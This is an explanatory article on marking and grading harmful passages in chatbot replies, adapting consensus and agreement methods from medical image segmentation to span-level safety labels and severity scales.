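# Marking harmful passages by degree: span-level safety labels and consensus methods from medical image segmentation

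## What safety labels are for, and how a text can be marked like a scan

A safety label is a recorded judgment about whether a piece of text is harmful. Companies and researchers who build chatbots collect hundreds of thousands of these labels, mostly on replies written by language models. They use them to train and test the software meant to keep chatbots from giving dangerous advice. Most of these labels are response-level, meaning they mark the whole reply as either safe or unsafe.

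Annotators could instead mark the harmful passages and grade each one by how harmful it is. Doctors do something similar when they outline tumours and organs on scans. They disagree about the outlines, and researchers in medical imaging have worked for more than twenty years on ways to merge them into one. The same problem arises when several people mark passages in a text.

### From a reply to a verdict

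*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Peking University labelled about 265,000 pairs, each made up of a user's question and a model's answer. The annotator sees the pair next to a suggested verdict with reasons from OpenAI's GPT-4. The annotator checks the pair against 19 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and copyright, and may label it "safe" only if it carries no risk in any of them. An unsafe pair also gets one of three severity levels, which applies to the pair as a whole. The team labelled 46% of the pairs unsafe.

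Judging the whole exchange at once makes sense because an answer may be harmless or harmful depending on the question, and a sensible answer can defuse a malicious question. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *BeaverTails*, an earlier dataset from the same university, and labeled each question and answer as a pair. They collected 3.34 annotations per pair on average, and the annotators agreed on safe or unsafe 81.68% of the time.

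Newer projects use more steps to reach a verdict. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had three language models label 32,460 samples. All three agreed on both the verdict and the categories of harm for 20,133 samples, and those labels were kept. Human adjudicators decided the other 12,327. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people label each example, choosing from four possible actions, including "warn" and "review", instead of two verdicts. When they disagree, a lead adjudicator and a separate model propose resolutions, and three uninvolved annotators vote. The first two labels matched on 85.51% of 27,819 judgments.

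Annotators disagree about a sizeable minority of labels, even when they have detailed rules. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave three annotators the same detailed definition of non-violent crime and asked whether a user intended it. The annotators disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations. For hate speech, a much narrower category, they disagreed on 23. After a vote or an adjudicator settles such a case, the final label doesn't show that the annotators disagreed.

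### Two uses

The obvious use of a safety label is to train a harm classifier, also called a guard model, which judges whether a prompt or a response is harmful. It sits between the user and the chatbot and can block messages in either direction. These classifiers need a lot of examples. The Qwen Team (2025) trained the ones in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* on more than 1.19 million, and many of the labels came from a vote among several versions of the team's own language models. The team also added a middle verdict, "controversial", because organisations disagree about what is safe. To find controversial cases, it trained a strict classifier and a loose one, and gave the new label to examples on which the two conflicted. The label records that a reply is disputable, but not which sentence caused the dispute.

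Developers also use safety labels to train reward models, which learn from human judgments to score responses. They then train the chatbot further to give responses that score well. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues train two such models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, which they call a cost model. Each response has one safety label, *s*, which is +1 if the response is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. Training minimises −log σ(*s* × *C*), where *C* is the cost model's single score for the whole response and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. This quantity is small when harmful responses have large positive scores and harmless ones have large negative scores.

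OpenAI has used a finer safety scale, but still with one score for the whole reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward used for GPT-5, *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is the helpfulness of the final response and *s* is its safety, both scored between 0 and 1. A reply with *h* = 0.9 and a borderline safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45. If a reply contains a severe violation, *s* is 0 and so is the reward, however good the rest of the reply is.

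People who use a safety label later cannot recover information it leaves out. Berlin and Swanda make this point about single labels that don't distinguish a user's harmful intent from harmful content in the conversation. It applies equally to labels that don't record where the harm is.

### What a radiologist draws

A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices through the body. To outline a lesion, a radiologist opens the stack in a drawing program, traces the lesion's edge on one slice, and does the same on each following slice. Software then joins the tracings into a solid shape. For *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models*, one radiologist traced the lesions of 599 patients with severe pneumonia by hand, then repeated all the tracings at least a month later as a check. A second radiologist independently traced the lesions of 30 of these patients.

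The finished shape is a set of voxels, which are the smallest cells of a three-dimensional image, as pixels are of a flat one. The set that one annotator marks is that annotator's mask. A computer can store the mask as a row of digits, with a one for each voxel inside the shape and a zero for each voxel outside it.

*Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Medical Image Segmentation* (Yang, Zamzmi and colleagues) gives the usual reasons for asking several people to mark the same image: to capture a range of opinion, reduce individual bias, and make up for differences in experience or fatigue. Their outlines can differ greatly. In *Effects of interobserver and interdisciplinary segmentation variabilities on CT-based radiomics*, three radiologists and three radiation oncologists outlined the same pancreatic tumours. The radiologists' outlines enclosed 35.6 cubic centimetres on average and the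 oncologists' 54.1, about 50% more.

Experts can also disagree about whether there is anything to outline. The best-known example is LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest scans in which four radiologists looked for nodules, small lumps in the lung. Each worked alone at first, then saw the others' anonymised marks and could revise their own. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation* (Cho, 2026) reports that only 33.9% of the nodules were outlined by all four radiologists, and 29.2% were outlined by only one. Some of this disagreement may come from the rules. The radiologists outlined only nodules they judged to be at least 3 millimetres across, so two of them could see the same nodule and disagree about whether it was large enough to outline.

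Besides outlining the nodule, each LIDC-IDRI radiologist rated how likely it was to be malignant, from 1 to 5, as *Automatic weighing attribute to retrieve similar lung cancer nodules* describes. An annotator of text would produce nearly the same kind of data by marking a passage and grading it.

### The same marks on a text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reply is a sequence of tokens, just as a scan is a block of voxels. A span is a continuous stretch of the reply, which an annotator marks by its start and end. The tokens inside an annotator's spans make up that annotator's mask. A grade is the annotator's rating, on an ordered scale, of how harmful a span or a whole reply is.

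The simplest way to combine several masks is to count. Yang and colleagues add up the annotators' masks to get the number of people who marked each pixel. Dividing by the number of annotators gives the vote share, the fraction who marked a given pixel, voxel, token or clause. A cut-off turns the shares back into a plain mask. *Assessing Agreement between Radiomic Features Computed for Multiple CT Imaging Settings* counted a voxel as part of a lung lesion if at least two of three radiologists had included it. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) applies the same rule to tokens in text. Its annotators were marking hallucinations, passages with no basis in the source material, rather than harm, but the counting works the same way.

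Another option is to skip the cut-off and use the share itself as a soft label, which is a training target between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The hallucination dataset in *Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) stores both soft and hard labels. A soft entry has a start, an end and a probability, for example 10, 12 and 0.2, while a hard entry has only a start and an end.

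### Ten clauses about cleaning

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to clean a bathroom, and the reply has ten clauses. Most of it is ordinary advice, but clauses 6 and 7 tell the user to mix two products that together give off a toxic gas, and to use the mixture with the door shut. Clause 5 introduces these instructions, and clause 8 adds a tip. Five annotators, A to E, grade every clause from 0 (harmless) to 3 (most harmful). Any grade above 0 counts as a mark.

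| Clause | What it does | A | B | C | D | E | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Lists brushes and cloths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Names a cleaning product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Names another product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Leads into the dangerous advice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | Dangerous advice: combine the products | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 |
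| 7 | Dangerous advice: use them with the door shut | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 8 | Adds a tip | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 9 | Describes rinsing the surfaces | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Closes the reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clause 8 has three marks out of five, so its value is 3/5 = 0.6. Real annotation usually works on tokens rather than clauses, which would make the table longer but wouldn't change how to read it.

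With response-level labels, all five annotators would have recorded "unsafe", because each found something to mark. The dataset would show perfect agreement, even though D marked one clause and E marked six. The single label would also have hidden that nobody objected to clauses 1, 2, 9 and 10, that the worst harm is in two of the ten clauses, and that B and E saw a problem already in the lead-in. A classifier trained only on this label gets no direct information to distinguish the toxic mixture from the advice about rinsing.

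Some standard measures quantify these differences. Two of them, sensitivity and specificity, require a correct answer to compare with, so suppose that clauses 6 and 7 are truly harmful and the other eight are not. (In practice nobody has the correct answer, which is why the merging methods exist.) Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful clauses that an annotator marks. D marks one of the two, so D's sensitivity is 1/2 = 0.5, and E marks both, so E's is 2/2 = 1. Specificity is the share of truly harmless clauses that an annotator leaves unmarked. D leaves all eight unmarked, so D's specificity is 8/8 = 1, and E leaves four, so E's is 4/8 = 0.5. Both measures are needed to show that D misses harmful clauses and E marks harmless ones.

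Prevalence is the share of all units that truly belong to the marked class, here 2/10 = 0.2. It matters because when prevalence is low, an annotator can be right about most units without marking any. Here, that annotator would be right about eight clauses in ten, and in a reply of a hundred clauses with the same two harmful ones, 98 in a hundred. Whole responses also have a prevalence, which depends heavily on where they come from. The 46% in *PKU-SafeRLHF* reflects prompts designed to provoke harm. Harmful content is rare in ordinary traffic, so Berlin and Swanda had to oversample suspicious conversations to get enough of it, then reweight their results.

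The Dice score compares two masks without needing a correct answer. It is twice the size of the overlap divided by the sum of the two sizes, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. A marked two clauses and B marked four, with two in common, so their score is 2 × 2/(2 + 4) = 0.67. For D and E it is 2 × 1/(1 + 6) = 0.29. The average over all ten pairs of annotators is 0.61, though the five would have agreed completely if they had given only a verdict on the reply. In the pancreatic study, the oncologists' outlines had a mean Dice score of 0.81 with the consensus outline, and the radiologists' had 0.69.

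### Where, how bad, and who says so

The table records where the harm is, how bad it is, and who marked it. Annotators can agree on one of these and disagree on another. A and B give clauses 6 and 7 the same grades but disagree about whether the harm extends to the clauses on either side. A and D both mark clause 7, but A grades it 3 and D grades it 2. The vote share of 0.4 for clause 5 comes from B and E, the two who mark most freely. The same share from A and D, who mark least, would be better evidence of harm. The medical algorithm STAPLE (2004) accounts for this by estimating each annotator's reliability along with the true mask.

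A single average doesn't show how much annotators disagreed. Yang and colleagues average severity ranks for cervical lesions, after converting the ranks to points. When four annotators ranked an area the most severe (23 points) and one ranked it second (18 points), the average was (4 × 23 + 18)/5 = 22. That average is easy to interpret because the annotators largely agreed. The average for clause 8 is harder to interpret. Its grades of 0, 2, 1, 0 and 2 average 1.0, but so would five grades of 1 from annotators who all thought the tip slightly harmful.

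## Where the harm is: what counts as a harmful span

The five annotators of the cleaning reply had no definition of a harmful passage, which may explain some of their disagreement. A request to mark the harmful part of a text can mean at least four things, which pick out different clauses of the same reply.

### Four things to mark

Some words, such as slurs and swearwords, are offensive in themselves. An annotator hardly needs to read the surrounding sentence to find them, and a program can find many of them with a word list.

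A rationale is the text an annotator points to as the reason for a verdict, and it need not contain any offensive word. *CANS* (2026), which describes a way to steer language models through individual neurons, has separate span types for a "toxic cue" and for "contextual" text. An annotator can mark a span as contextual without judging its words to be toxic.

The smallest removal is the least text that must be deleted to make the reply harmless. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes an experiment along these lines, in which GPT-4o-mini made harmful responses benign only by deleting tokens, and the deleted tokens counted as harmful. The paper's final dataset, FineHarm, marks the content words of harmful sentences instead.

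An onset label records only the point from which a response counts as unsafe. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a classifier that reads responses while the chatbot is still writing them. They put the onset at the first character of the earliest span that makes the response unsafe. They label every token after that point unsafe too, as the Qwen Team does in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

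None of the ten clauses about cleaning contains an offensive word, so a word list would find nothing. To compare the other meanings, suppose clauses 6 and 7 each name both products. Clause 6 is an instruction to make a toxic gas, which is enough to justify the verdict "unsafe", so an annotator asked for a rationale could stop there. But if only clause 6 were deleted, the user would still be working with both products behind a closed door in clause 7. The smallest removal that makes the answer safe is therefore clauses 6 and 7. An onset label marks everything from the start of clause 6 to the end, including the advice about rinsing.

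| Meaning | What the annotator marks | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive words | Words that are offensive in themselves | None |
| Rationale | Enough text to justify the verdict | 6 |
| Smallest removal | The least text whose deletion makes the reply harmless | 6 and 7 |
| Onset label | Everything from the point where the reply becomes unsafe | 6 to 10 |

Two annotators who agree completely about the danger can appear to disagree because they mark different kinds of span. If one marks only the rationale and the other marks everything from the onset, a span that contains the rationale and is five times as long, their Dice score is 2 × 1/(1 + 5) = 0.33.

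The smallest removal is the easiest of these to define exactly. Given a written policy, a prompt, and a response that breaks the policy, a set of spans is the harmful part of the response if deleting the whole set makes the response comply, but deleting only some of it does not.

The definition has to mention the policy because people disagree about what is harmful. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about alcohol, which is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and fine elsewhere. The definition also has to mention the prompt because, as *BeaverTails* argues, whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question.

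More than one set of spans can fit the definition. Suppose that clause 6 said only "combine the two" and clause 7 "use them with the door shut". Deleting either clause 3 or clause 4 would then leave the user not knowing what to combine, so the smallest removal would be a clause that only names a cleaning product. This may be why Annotator E marked both of those clauses.

### Toxic spans in news comments

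The best-known effort to have people mark harmful passages is from 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The organisers of SemEval, a regular series of language-processing competitions, asked teams to write software that finds the toxic spans in online comments. The comments came from Civil Comments, a start-up that had readers of news sites review one another's posts until it closed in 2017.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) made the reference spans for *SemEval-2021 Task 5* from comments that a majority of at least three earlier raters had found toxic. They asked new raters "what parts of the comments are responsible for this", and the raters highlighted word sequences of any length. A rater who thought the comment wasn't toxic, or that the whole comment deserved marking, ticked a box and highlighted nothing. The organisers wanted seven raters for each comment, though some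 comments had as few as two. A character counted as toxic if a majority of the raters had highlighted it, and each unbroken run of toxic characters became a span.

The raters were asked for a rationale, but they mostly marked offensive words. Most spans in the training set are a single word, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), by one of the competing teams, gives an average span length of 2.29 words. Systems were ranked by their character-level Dice score, averaged over comments. The winner scored 70.83%, and a list of words that often appeared inside the training spans and not outside them scored 64.98% without using context.

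Some toxic comments ended up with no span. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) counts 485 of them among the 7,939 training comments, or 6.1%. One reads "So is his mother. They are silver spoon parasites." *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) suggests that disagreement among the raters may be one cause. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also mention toxic comments that contain no obviously toxic words.

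The counting rule also leaves some comments empty, with no span in the reference. A rater who ticked the box for the whole comment highlighted nothing, so their vote counted the same as that of a rater who found the comment harmless. Suppose that three of seven raters highlight an insult and the other four tick the box. All seven object to the comment, but no character has a majority, so the reference is empty. In the competition, a system got full marks on an empty comment if it returned no span and zero if it returned any, and many systems returned spans for these comments.

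Comments with no reference span were much more common in the follow-up dataset, ToxicSpans, where they made up about 5,000 of roughly 11,000. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) used three raters for each comment and kept the characters that at least two had highlighted. The paper describes one kind of comment that raters can't mark, a sarcastic remark implying that people of a particular origin are inferior. The toxicity is in the message as a whole rather than in particular words.

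Many of the 5,000 comments with no marked span may have seemed acceptable to the new raters, so they should not all be counted as harm without a location. In a check on 87 comments from the same dataset, a majority of five raters found only 51 toxic.

### Related spans in prompts

In *REMEDy*, Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026) mark the prompts that users send to chatbots. Their dataset has 6,011 prompts, 3,000 of them unsafe. A language model generated about 12% of the prompts by paraphrasing existing ones, to add examples of rare categories.

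The scheme has 14 categories of malicious span, such as "crime act" and "harmful instrument", and six categories of target. A further category, "harmless", covers text that looks dangerous but isn't. Annotators mark whole expressions, and one span may lie inside another. In "Explain how to steal from a church", they mark "steal from a church" as a crime and "church" as its target. In "How do I kill the lights?", they mark "kill the lights" as harmless. Each prompt also keeps the overall label of malicious, doubtful or benign from its source collection.

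People marked the first 1,000 prompts by hand and revised the rules as they went. A language model then drafted the spans for the remaining prompts, and people corrected the drafts. Correcting a draft takes less work than marking a prompt from scratch, but a reviewer may accept a boundary that they would have placed elsewhere themselves.

The paper's agreement figures come from seven people who rated the spans that a trained model had marked in 100 malicious prompts. Pairs of raters gave the same score 85.7% of the time on whether the spans justified the verdict, and 69.6% of the time on whether any span was wrong or irrelevant. Judging finished spans is probably easier than marking them, so these figures are weak evidence of how consistently people would mark the same prompt.

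Piano and colleagues also tested their models on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts in which annotators had usually marked a word or a short phrase. They measured the overlap between two spans as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B found 70% of the annotators' spans when a match required an overlap of at least 0.5, and 95% when it required at least 0.1. The model mostly marked the right place but included more text than the annotators had.

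### Is harm local?

Marking harmful spans makes sense only if the harm lies in particular parts of a response, annotators can find those parts, and knowing their location is useful to somebody.

The cleaning reply was written to keep the harm local, with eight of its ten clauses harmless. In the main training set of Lenin and colleagues, by contrast, just 2.2% of the unsafe responses (3,122 out of 144,721) open with something harmless. For the other 97.8%, an onset label marks the whole response and adds nothing to a response-level label. These responses came largely from models with weakened safety training, which tend to start answering at once. A response that is unsafe from its first word may still contain harmless passages later, which an onset label can't show.

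Language models, which now do much of the marking, have more trouble finding harm in longer texts. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences, 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences in longer lists, and they recognised explicit harm more consistently than implicit harm. The sentences were unrelated social media posts and comments, each labelled on its own, so no label depended on the surrounding sentences. In a connected text, a model or a person would also have to notice harm that builds up across sentences.

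Which span is useful depends on how it will be used. A human moderator reviewing a long post wants a rationale, to see quickly why the post was flagged. Someone editing a reply to make it safe needs the smallest removal. For a classifier that interrupts a chatbot mid-sentence, the span must mark the onset. A dataset made for one of these purposes may serve another badly, and span labels are expensive. Pavlopoulos and colleagues estimate in the 2022 paper that marking toxic spans costs about three times as much as labelling whole comments.

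### Four hard cases

The main objection to spans is that harm often comes from how the parts of a text combine, rather than from any one part. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at Ant Group, makes this argument against labelling single tokens, whose meaning depends too much on the words around them. The objection is stronger for some texts than for others.

A reply might explain how to make something dangerous in four steps, each of which could come from a school chemistry book. Deleting any one step makes the recipe useless, so the exact definition has four equally good answers, each a single step that is harmless on its own. If five annotators each mark the step that seems decisive to them, it is quite possible that no step gets more than two votes, in which case a majority vote would leave the dangerous reply with no span marked as harmful.

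The onset of such a recipe is no clearer. Lenin and colleagues give the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. An annotator who knows how the reply ends may put the onset at this opening. A classifier trained on that label will also interrupt the textbook overview. *FreoStream* (2026) describes frequent blocking of sensitive but benign text as a general weakness of classifiers that judge a reply before it is complete.

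A harmful quotation inside a refusal is easier to label. Suppose a user asks for help with a threatening letter, and the chatbot declines, quoting the threat to explain why. An annotator looking for offensive words would mark the quotation. Under the other three meanings, the annotator would mark nothing, because the reply is safe as it stands. That changes if the quoted text is itself dangerous, such as working instructions, because a reader can use it even inside a refusal.

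Some replies only look like refusals. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* reports cases in which a chatbot said it couldn't help and then provided other harmful content.

The two annotators in that 2026 paper also labelled replies non-harmful when they could judge them only from the context, though these made up less than 1%.

When a disclaimer precedes harmful advice, only the advice belongs in the span, because deleting the advice makes the reply safe and deleting the disclaimer does not. Lenin and colleagues apply the same rule to onsets. If a reply opens by refusing and then gives a harmful procedure, they label it unsafe and place the onset where the procedure begins. In their main training set, 7% of responses partly refuse and partly comply.

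Which part of a story counts as harmful depends on its content. If a character recites instructions that would work outside the story, the fictional frame is irrelevant, and deleting the instructions removes the danger. Most policies would allow a villain's threats, even though the words are menacing. A story written to make readers despise an ethnic group may convey its message through the plot, by who is punished and who is rewarded, so an annotator could delete any single sentence without changing the message.

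### Longer units, linked spans and a second label

One reply to the objection is to mark longer units. A sentence has a more stable meaning than a token, and an annotator who must choose whole sentences can't leave out half a phrase. But marking single sentences doesn't help with a recipe whose steps are in different sentences. For its test set, *SingProbe Technical Report* therefore describes a method that labels the reply up to the end of each sentence: sentence 1, then sentences 1 and 2, and so on. The harm starts at the sentence where the label first becomes unsafe. In the four-step recipe, this could be the step that completes the dangerous procedure, even if that step would look harmless alone. But the method doesn't show where the harm ends, or separate the steps that matter from the small talk between them.

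Linked spans would keep that information. An annotator could mark all four steps and record that they are harmful together, without judging any one of them separately. The nested spans of Piano and colleagues are a modest version of this, since they capture an act and its target in the same prompt. Linking steps across a long reply is more work, and two annotators who mark the same steps might still group them differently. A program that merges their marks would also have to treat each group as a unit, because voting on the steps separately could leave only two of the four, a fragment that isn't harmful.

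The simplest way to make clear what an empty set of spans means is to keep a response-level label beside the spans. If the label is "safe", there was nothing to mark, and if it is "unsafe", the annotators found harm but couldn't attach it to a passage. Raters need separate boxes for "not harmful" and "harmful as a whole", and the rule that merges their annotations has to count those ticks. The ToxicSpans data records which box each rater ticked, so a researcher could recover the difference, but the reference spans don't include it.

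A response-level label also helps prevent readers from judging how harmful a reply is by how much of it is marked. A reply with one marked insult and a reply with one marked bomb-making step both have a short span, so span length doesn't show which is worse.

### Which harms have a span

A harmful span is well defined when there is only one smallest passage whose deletion would remove the harm, and different annotators would choose it. This is true of slurs, direct threats, most insults, a home address that the reply should have withheld, and a single dangerous instruction among safe ones, as in the cleaning reply.

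When a procedure is spread over several steps, its harmful part is well defined only if annotators mark the steps as a group. Annotators also need a rule about how much supporting text, such as lists of materials, to include. Without that rule, some will mark only the decisive step and others will mark the whole page.

Sarcasm, insinuation and stories with a hateful message usually have no specific passage that contains the harm. Annotators who are asked to find one anyway will highlight something because the task requires it. A response-level label records these harms more accurately than span labels do.

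Harm by omission has no span to mark. A reply about a medicine may be accurate in every sentence and still be dangerous because it leaves out a warning that the medicine must not be taken with alcohol. Making that reply safe requires adding the warning rather than deleting a passage.

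## How harmful: what a grade measures

A span records where the harm is, and a grade records how bad it is. Many safety tools report a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a grade but may be a severity (how bad the harm would be), a probability (how likely the text is to be harmful at all), or a vote share (the fraction of people who judge it harmful).

### Three numbers between 0 and 1

Google's *Safety settings*, written for developers who use its Gemini models, illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, but the second describes something worse. The filters described there block text by probability alone, so they can let through text that is unlikely to be unsafe but would be very harmful if it were.

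Google's cloud service scores the probability and the severity of harm separately. A sample output in *Safety and content filters* gives a response 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. A developer can set the service to block a response when either score is too high. Multiplying the scores would be a mistake, because the result would be 0.18 both for an almost certain but minor harm (probability 0.9, severity 0.2) and for an unlikely but serious one (probability 0.2, severity 0.9).

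A score called "severity" may not measure how harmful a text is. *Score definitions*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, defines its severity score as how strongly a text matches the criteria for a category such as insults, and distinguishes this from how sure the model is. "You're an idiot" matches the definition of an insult about as well as any text could, but the harm can still be minor.

The score from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, is closer to a vote share. QCRI's *Perspective API*, a page from a computing institute in Qatar, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as belonging to a category. A score of 0.6 therefore means that about six in ten readers would put the comment in that category.

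Vote share and the probability of harm can differ widely. Annotator D gave clause 6 of the cleaning reply a grade of 0, perhaps because D didn't know that the two products react. If none of the five annotators had known, the vote share would have been 0, even though the gas would have been just as toxic. Vote share is better evidence of harm for an insult, since that harm depends largely on how people take it.

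These numbers are easy to confuse once software puts them on the same scale. Mozilla.ai publishes a library that gives developers one interface to many safety tools. According to its page *Azure Content Safety*, the library divides Microsoft's 0-to-7 severity level by 7 and calls the result a score. Another page, *OpenAI Moderation*, covers a classifier whose scores are calibrated, meaning they should match how often the classifier is right. A developer who sets a cut-off of 0.5 for both tools limits severity in the first and the chance of harm in the second.

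A classifier's confidence is also a poor substitute for severity. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) graded unsafe responses by severity and measured the probability existing classifiers gave to "unsafe". For two of them, the average probability did not rise steadily with severity, and one of these, Llama Guard 3, averaged above 0.9 at every level. This is to be expected from training on yes-or-no labels, because a classifier can be very sure that a mild insult is an insult.

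### What the average loses

Clause 8's grades of 0, 2, 1, 0 and 2 average 1.0. This average equals the vote share (0.6) multiplied by the mean grade among the annotators who marked the clause (5/3, or about 1.67). A clause that all five annotators graded 1 has the same average, because its vote share and mean grade are both 1.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the average by minimising (*f* − 1.0)², where *f* is the classifier's output. The target is 1.0 for both clauses, so training pushes both outputs towards it. The wording of the clauses may differ in ways that would show which one people disagree about, but minimising this error doesn't train the classifier to detect those differences. A moderator might want to send only clause 8 to a human reviewer, because two people found it fairly harmful and two found nothing wrong, but couldn't tell from the classifier's output which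 clause to send.

If several people already grade each clause, recording both numbers takes no extra annotation, since both come from the same five grades. It does require another column in the dataset, another output from the classifier, and a decision about how to use the result. Storing the count of annotators at each grade (two 0s, one 1 and two 2s) would preserve even more information.

Getting several people to grade the same text takes the most work. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators gave a category and a severity tier to about 25 prompts or responses an hour from scratch, and about 90 when they corrected a language model's draft. Five grades for one response would therefore take 12 minutes of work from scratch, or a little over 3 minutes with drafts. Grading separate spans would presumably take longer. Drafts also make the vote share less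 informative, because five people who correct the same draft are no longer judging independently.

### Scales and their anchors

An anchor is a description of when to use a particular grade. Without anchors, each annotator decides what a 2 means.

Yin and colleagues wrote anchors for each of 11 topics. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 run from low to extreme risk. Seven dimensions guide the levels:

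- intention: whether the text is educational or malicious
- content: whether it discusses, instructs or endorses
- impact: whether it affects individuals or groups
- context: whether it is harmful in every context or only in some
- subjectivity: whether it reports facts or gives opinions
- attitude: whether it warns against the harm or supports it
- graphic detail: whether it contains any

For privacy invasion, level 1 includes news reports and educational discussion of data breaches. Level 2 covers general or fictional accounts of how to invade someone's privacy, and level 3 covers detailed instructions or real personal data, such as an identity number. Level 4 includes practical strategies for obtaining government or commercial secrets.

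In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues define three levels of harm by how far the harm reaches and who must deal with it. Minor harm causes slight discomfort, breaks no law and can be handled with simple personal measures. Moderate harm may injure or kill individuals and requires the government or professionals to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to address. In the privacy category, accidentally giving away a friend's contact details is minor, while leaking millions of sensitive records is severe. Some categories lack a level, such as copyright, which has no severe harm, and human trafficking, which has no minor harm.

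*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji and colleagues) grades the event, while *BingoGuard* (Yin and colleagues) mostly grades what the text does, so the same text can get different grades. Detailed instructions for spying on one person reach level 3 of 4 in *BingoGuard*, but harm to one person can't be severe in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Most annotators of the cleaning reply gave its toxic mixture the top grade, but it would be only moderate in *PKU-SafeRLHF* because it endangers one household.

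Both scales have weak points. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, 72.5% of the unsafe pairs are graded moderate, so the grade often adds little to the unsafe label. In *BingoGuard*, annotators who see several possible readings of a response must grade it by the least harmful one. Its example is a text about consuming "coke", which could be a drug or a soft drink. A low grade can therefore mean that a text is certainly mild or possibly severe, so a scale meant for severity also reflects probability.

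Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, mix the two on purpose. They built safety classifiers for Southeast Asia and needed labels for hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples in each language. Their scale has five ordered classes, each with a value *s*. "Safe" counts as 0, "sensitive" as 0.5 and "harmful" as 1, and two in-between classes for borderline cases count as 0.25 and 0.75. A language model reasons through each example ten times and picks a class each time, and *P*(*c*) is the share of runs that picked class *c*. The expected severity is

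*h* = Σ *s*(*c*) × *P*(*c*),

summed over the five classes. Below 0.33 the final label is "safe", above 0.66 it is "harmful", and otherwise it is "sensitive".

If all ten runs pick "sensitive", *h* is 0.5. If five pick "safe" and five pick "harmful", *h* is (5 × 0 + 5 × 1)/10, which is also 0.5. So *h* doesn't distinguish consistent votes for "sensitive" from an even split between "safe" and "harmful", just as the average doesn't distinguish clause 8 from a clause with five grades of 1. The ten votes also come from one model, so they show how much its reasoning varies, but they may all repeat the same mistake about a local custom.

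### Thirty seconds of a song

*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur and colleagues, October 2026) grades toxic segments of Punjabi songs by severity. Four native speakers labeled 2,396 segments from 397 songs. Of these, 705 are toxic: 112 mild, 357 moderate and 236 severe.

Software cut the songs into segments of about 30 seconds before annotation, so the annotators didn't choose where a segment began or ended. An annotator judged each segment as a whole, using the lyrics, sound and video. A segment graded severe may contain a single explicit threat or threats throughout. Grading by segment is much finer than giving one grade to a whole song, but each grade is still closer to a response-level label on a short text than to a span-level label.

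The anchors also mix the amount of harm with its intensity. A single profanity or a brief mention of harmful behaviour is mild, sustained glorification is moderate, and explicit violence, a named target or incitement is severe. With real spans, length would show whether the harm was brief or sustained, so the grade could measure intensity alone.

Of the segments, 2,238 had one annotator each, so they have no vote share to record. The other 158 had four each. For these, a majority vote decides whether the segment is toxic, with ties going to "toxic". The annotators who called it toxic then decide its severity by majority, with ties going to the higher grade. If two annotators find a segment harmless, one finds it moderate and one finds it severe, both votes tie and the final label is "toxic, severe", which only one of the four chose. Kaur and colleagues kept the individual records, so a user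 of the dataset can apply a different rule.

This dataset codes mild segments as 0 and non-toxic segments as −1. Merging it with a dataset in which 0 means safe, without changing the codes, will mislabel every mild segment as safe.

### When grades can be averaged

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only the order of the grades, so a 3 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily by the same amount as a 2 is worse than a 1. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps between numbers mean equal differences in what is measured. An average depends on these gaps, so the average of ordinal grades depends partly on how the grades were numbered.

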